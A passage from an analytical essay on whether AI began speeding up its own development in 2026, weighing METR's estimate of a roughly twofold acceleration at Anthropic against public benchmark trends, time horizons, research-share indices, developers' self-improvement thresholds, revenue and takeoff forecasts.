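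How small is unclear, because efficiency is not the same as intelligence. Thorstad is suspicious of any scale on which AI became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which is roughly the growth Moore's law would give. A billionfold gain in software efficiency might produce a huge number of competent AI researchers but no superintelligence. Ord makes a similar point when he calls the standard model a "labour explosion", though he treats it as a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. The link between efficiency and intelligence seems to me the weakest part of the inference from r to takeoff speed.

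### How strong the feedback is now

The returns parameter describes what would happen once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's partial loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress without any growth in human researchers or computing power. They multiply three numbers, and the product must exceed one for this to happen.

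The first number is the return to research, which plays the same role as r. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. The second is how much better AI becomes when its algorithms improve. They estimate a gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold. The third is how much one extra point on the index raises research productivity. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate the value needed for acceleration to sustain itself. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point must make research at least 15% more productive.

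Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% for each point. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is only 4%. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

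An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, it rose 19% per point over those four, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% average would exceed it. But effort may now be growing much faster than that, which would imply lower returns and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows which numbers AI companies would have to publish to settle the matter.

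The loop could also pass the threshold and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts one of them to 0.5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole process becomes less than twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the part that AI hasn't improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts. They also think AI progress might accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, including optimizing algorithms, well before it accelerates on the broader work the economy depends on.

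Even a lasting self-sustaining acceleration could be slow. Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year when the loop passes the threshold. The growth rate then takes about 11 months to double if e is 0.5, but about 45 years if e is 0.01.

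## What the markers show in 2026

People can now roughly measure whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

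Other markers are less direct. They track how capable AI is, how much research it does or how much people pay for it, and a rise in any of these gives little information about how long a takeoff would last.

### Twice as fast at one company

METR's figure is based partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index of AI test results, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it hasn't released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

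METR's overall estimate is looser: METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR also drew on interviews and internal data that the public can't see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says explaining the speed-up could give other developers a road map.

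METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to share its highest-level conclusions, which is a good reason to believe that progress sped up. There is less reason to rely on its account of the cause, because so much of the reasoning is missing. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution equals about 80% of the old rate, and without it Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

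The speed-up also depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year would have brought 20 points instead of 15, 29 points is a speed-up of only 1.45 times. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved at other work.

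### A jump or a steeper line

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and then a new model from a much bigger training run adds an extra 14 points at once. The year's gain is 29 points, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. The two cases can be told apart only later, when the index either goes back to gaining 15 points a year or gains another 29.

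Toby Ord thinks something like this explains part of METR's result. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives his argument that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that, after allowing for a one-off jump, progress has sped up by a factor of about 1.4. When dprkay replotted the data, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well.

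The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. He may well be right, but outsiders can't use redacted evidence to choose between 1.4 and 2. METR's own alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were near 2.

The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, someone could still argue that there was one step up at Mythos and no change in the rate otherwise. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5. This illustrates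 the problem with private models, where outsiders still see an old trend after a laboratory has moved to a new one.

METR got a smaller figure, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while by adopting what they already know, and we could learn little about self-improvement from such a gain. Another possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

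### What the public tests can still measure

The best public scores haven't sped up in the same way. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the top score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 165 by September 2026. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, it would have reached about 178. The actual top score was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

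Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, with progress on its index becoming about 90% faster in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizons becoming 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more training by trial and error. AI was doing little AI research at the time. A near-doubling of the pace is therefore not by itself evidence of a feedback loop, because a new method can also cause it. Anthropic's doubling is more notable because most of its baseline comes after the 2024 acceleration.

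METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI completes successfully half the time. METR measures length by estimating how long the task takes a skilled person, regardless of how long the AI spends on it. The latest usable reading is "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours would both pass nearly all of them. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust. METR's time-horizon curve, the best known in AI forecasting, therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring.

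Changing the test can also change the trend. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. Its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the second GPT-4 version became 3.6 times as large, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Anyone who compares an old model's horizon from the earlier set with a new model's from the later one will find an acceleration that is partly due to the change of test.

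Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the problem is more basic, because tests that a computer can mark leave out most of the messiness of real work. In data on how OpenAI's staff use AI, he found that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. His finding is consistent with METR's estimate because that estimate covers only well-specified tasks at Anthropic.

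Tests can also understate progress, because once a model gets nearly every question right, its score has almost no room to rise. METR notes that AI's math scores haven't been rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

Even a perfect trend in time horizons wouldn't show when human-level AI will arrive. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), Ord points out that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. An AI that can do any well-specified task that takes a person a month might still be poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

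### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic has an index that tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in Claude's judgment could affect both the research and the score.

The share of work AI does is also different from how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, a project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. But AI could double the speed of research without leading any of it, by helping people with every step. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from this kind of assistance, which is how the speed can double when the share is only 26%.

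Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. If Claude's share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would pass 50% around February 2027. That would meet the condition only if "leads under supervision" counts as substantial automation.

OpenAI's main claim, made in September, is that it has built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was OpenAI's own assessment, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after the intern.

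Staff estimates give the most dramatic numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and an individual's productivity is not the company's rate of progress. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

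Counting code is no better. Clark told his audience at the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. But a participant in a discussion of an analysis by METR's Kwa pointed out that the time researchers spend on other work limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half designing experiments and interpreting results, and every experiment needs the same amount of each. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could spend the whole week on design and interpretation, but would finish only twice as many experiments, using twice as much code.

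A tenfold rise in code therefore means researchers have changed how they work, perhaps by running many more experiments with less thought behind each. The extra experiments might be worthwhile if one leads to a breakthrough, but a tenfold rise in code does not imply a tenfold rise in progress. The same discussion includes a report of testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

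### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as one year's progress equalling two years' at the baseline rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic states that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling its researchers' productivity.

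In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The later estimate has a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to show whether the models had crossed the threshold.

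On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Acting on a forecast makes sense because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that in the past it had noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But the public can't assess the forecast because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

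OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set the "High" threshold for self-improvement at AI as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. If such an assistant adds as much as a second person, research effort doubles, so progress becomes at most twice as fast, and less than that if experiments have to wait for chips. The "Critical" threshold was either a superhuman AI research scientist or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second is a fivefold speed-up, so a step that once took 20 weeks would take four.

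The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates, but gave no figure. Another was for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. This doesn't correspond to a single speed-up either, because replacing a team with AI at equal cost produces the same amount of research as before. Progress accelerates only if the company then runs more copies of the AI or faster ones. The same is true of Anthropic's replacement test.

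Companies revise these frameworks, so the dates matter. Under the wordings above, METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up would meet Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's first one, but fall well short of OpenAI's "Critical" one. A headline saying a company has "crossed the self-improvement threshold" could therefore refer to quite different amounts of acceleration, depending on the company.

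### Revenue, adoption and output

Revenue is the fastest-moving marker outside the laboratories. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026 to date.

Much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with sales of 100 and triples them every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined sales go from 110 to 400, then 1,900, then 12,700. Total annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold, though neither company's growth rate has changed. AI revenue as a whole will keep accelerating only if the faster company keeps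 up its pace once it makes up most of the market.

The share of firms that use AI is easy to misread. A bank counts as an adopter whether one employee uses a chatbot to shorten emails or AI runs its whole loans department. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if firms that already use AI later give it most of their work. A better marker would be the share of paid working hours that AI replaces or the share of a firm's tasks that it completes without help.

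World output shows no sign of takeoff yet, and Christiano's test can't give a result until growth is much faster. The absence of a sign in output is evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but only weak evidence about the speed of a takeoff that hasn't reached the economy.

### The markers side by side

Bostrom's three speeds apply to the period after AI reaches human level, but most of these markers cover the period before it, so the table's predictions are rough.

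| Marker | Latest value | Who measured it | Slow takeoff predicts | Moderate takeoff predicts | Hard takeoff predicts | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 in September 2026, rising about 14 points a year | Epoch AI | Steady or shrinking yearly gains | Yearly gains that grow several times larger | Any trend, then a leap within days | Poorly before human level |
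| Time horizon | At least 16 hours, March 2026 | METR | Doublings that take as long as now, or longer | Doublings that shrink from months to weeks | Any trend, then a leap | Hardly at all until METR has longer tasks |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice the 2024–25 rate, October 2026 | METR | A speed-up that settles or fades | A speed-up that keeps growing for a year or more | Possibly little speed-up until the last days | Best for slow against moderate, but only at one company |
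| Research led by Claude | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic | Years stuck on the hardest work | Close to 100% within a few years | Possibly a low share until a breakthrough | Somewhat, since a share is not a speed |
| "Automated research intern" | Reached, September 2026 | OpenAI | Many years from intern to superintelligence | A few years at most | Almost no time between the last steps | Not until AI reaches the later steps |
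| Revenue of frontier developers | Growing eightfold a year, 2026 to date | Todd | Growth that falls as markets fill up | High growth, unless companies keep their best AI private | Nothing in particular | Poorly |
| World output | Doublings of 20 years or more since 1975 | Christiano | Growth that rises over decades | A surge, perhaps delayed by slow adoption | No warning beforehand | Only after the event |

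The hard column is the least informative. An AI that lacks only one insight could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, whatever the earlier curves looked like. No reading in the table supports this possibility or rules it out. The markers are better at distinguishing slow from moderate takeoffs, because both should produce months or years of evidence.

### Forecasts of the time after AGI

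Most published forecasts say when AI will reach some level, and few say how long the next step will take, though one can sometimes work it out. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI research reaches double speed in early 2027 and AI is superintelligent by the end of that year. Less than a year passes between the two, and even less between human-level AI and superintelligence, so this would be a moderate or hard takeoff by Bostrom's durations. METR's finding suggests that AI research reached double speed a few months earlier than in the scenario. If the remaining steps took as long as they do in *AI 2027*, superintelligence would arrive around autumn 2027.

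A doubling in the pace of AI progress can be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain. 80,000 Hours describes how an explosion might go, with two years of progress at the old rate taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Those four rounds would bring eight years of progress in 22.5 months, though nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, which makes further acceleration more plausible. But it also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and that it wasn't confident in it.

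METR's findings changed some forecasters' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, said they made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year. These forecasts don't give the length of a takeoff, which also depends on when each man expects AI to reach human level.

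The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on two versions of AGI. In July 2026, its forecasters' median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to meet a stricter standard. These dates don't amount to a forecast of a four-year takeoff, because neither question is about superintelligence, and the gap between two medians can be very different from the gap forecasters expect between the two events.

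Suppose one forecaster expects the first milestone in 2027 and the second in 2028, another expects them in 2028 and 2040, and a third expects them in 2035 and 2036. The median dates are 2028 and 2036, eight years apart, yet two of the three forecasters expect a gap of one year. Forecasting sites can avoid this mismatch by asking how many months will pass between two defined milestones.

Ord expects a longer and less explosive path. His median date for AI that could transform the world is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred years away. He thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. He also thinks a newly built superintelligence might resemble an exceptionally bright graduate with no experience of the job. Becoming competent in senior roles could then take six months to 20 years, depending on the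 job. Millions of copies could practise in simulations and pool what they learn, but they couldn't gain experience of events that haven't happened yet, such as a future financial crisis.

Ord's 20 years could therefore follow even a three-day takeoff. That figure is how long a superintelligence might need before it can run a law firm or a large company, so it belongs on the social-impact scale. The few months in *AI 2027* measure a different interval.

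### Where 2026 belongs on the grid

AI in late 2026 is still in the top row, below human level overall. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training new models. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test based on a complex board game, in which AI struggled to learn from experience. This fits Bostrom's complaint that current systems lack continual learning.

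The column is still uncertain because revenue growth suggests fast social change but world output doesn't yet. It is therefore too early to say whether 2026 counts as part of a proto-singularity under the grid's rule.

The self-improvement loop has partly closed, which supports the label "proto-singularity" better than social change does. When Altman wrote about a "larval" version of the loop in 2025, there was little public evidence that it affected the pace of progress. An outside evaluator has since found that AI probably accounts for most of a doubling in that pace at a leading company. This is reasonable evidence for a proto-singularity in the ordinary, looser sense of the term.

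The case against is that a doubling is not enough. The pace of improvement in public test scores nearly doubled in 2024 because of a new training method, and no explosion followed. The figure for Anthropic could be as low as 1.3, covers tasks with checkable answers, and comes from a single company. It also doesn't settle Cunningham and colleagues' question of whether each improvement now speeds up research enough to keep the acceleration going by itself. If the pace stays at twice the old rate for the next decade, AI will have become a very good research tool, and few people will look back on 2026 as the beginning of a singularity. "Partial self-improvement, below human level" describes the evidence more exactly than "proto-singularity" does.

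The speed labels are harder to apply because people disagree about when to start measuring. If Jensen Huang was right in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived, by December nine months had passed without superintelligence. That rules out a hard takeoff from that starting point, but a moderate or slow one is still possible. If AGI hasn't arrived, the period Bostrom measures hasn't begun, and none of his three labels can be tested yet.

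Davidson's starting point has a similar problem, because neither a score of 167 nor a horizon of 16 hours measures the share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate. The AI Futures Project's automated coder has a more precise definition, but a rise in the amount of code that AI writes doesn't show that a company could keep up its pace without any human coders.

Smoothness is easier to test now because the test compares progress with its earlier curve and doesn't require anyone to recognise AGI. The best public scores have stayed close to a straight line since September 2024. Anthropic's scores have curved upwards since October 2025 and may have jumped with Mythos. Another year of scores from internal models would show whether the upward curve continues, if the tests are hard enough and Anthropic lets someone publish the results.
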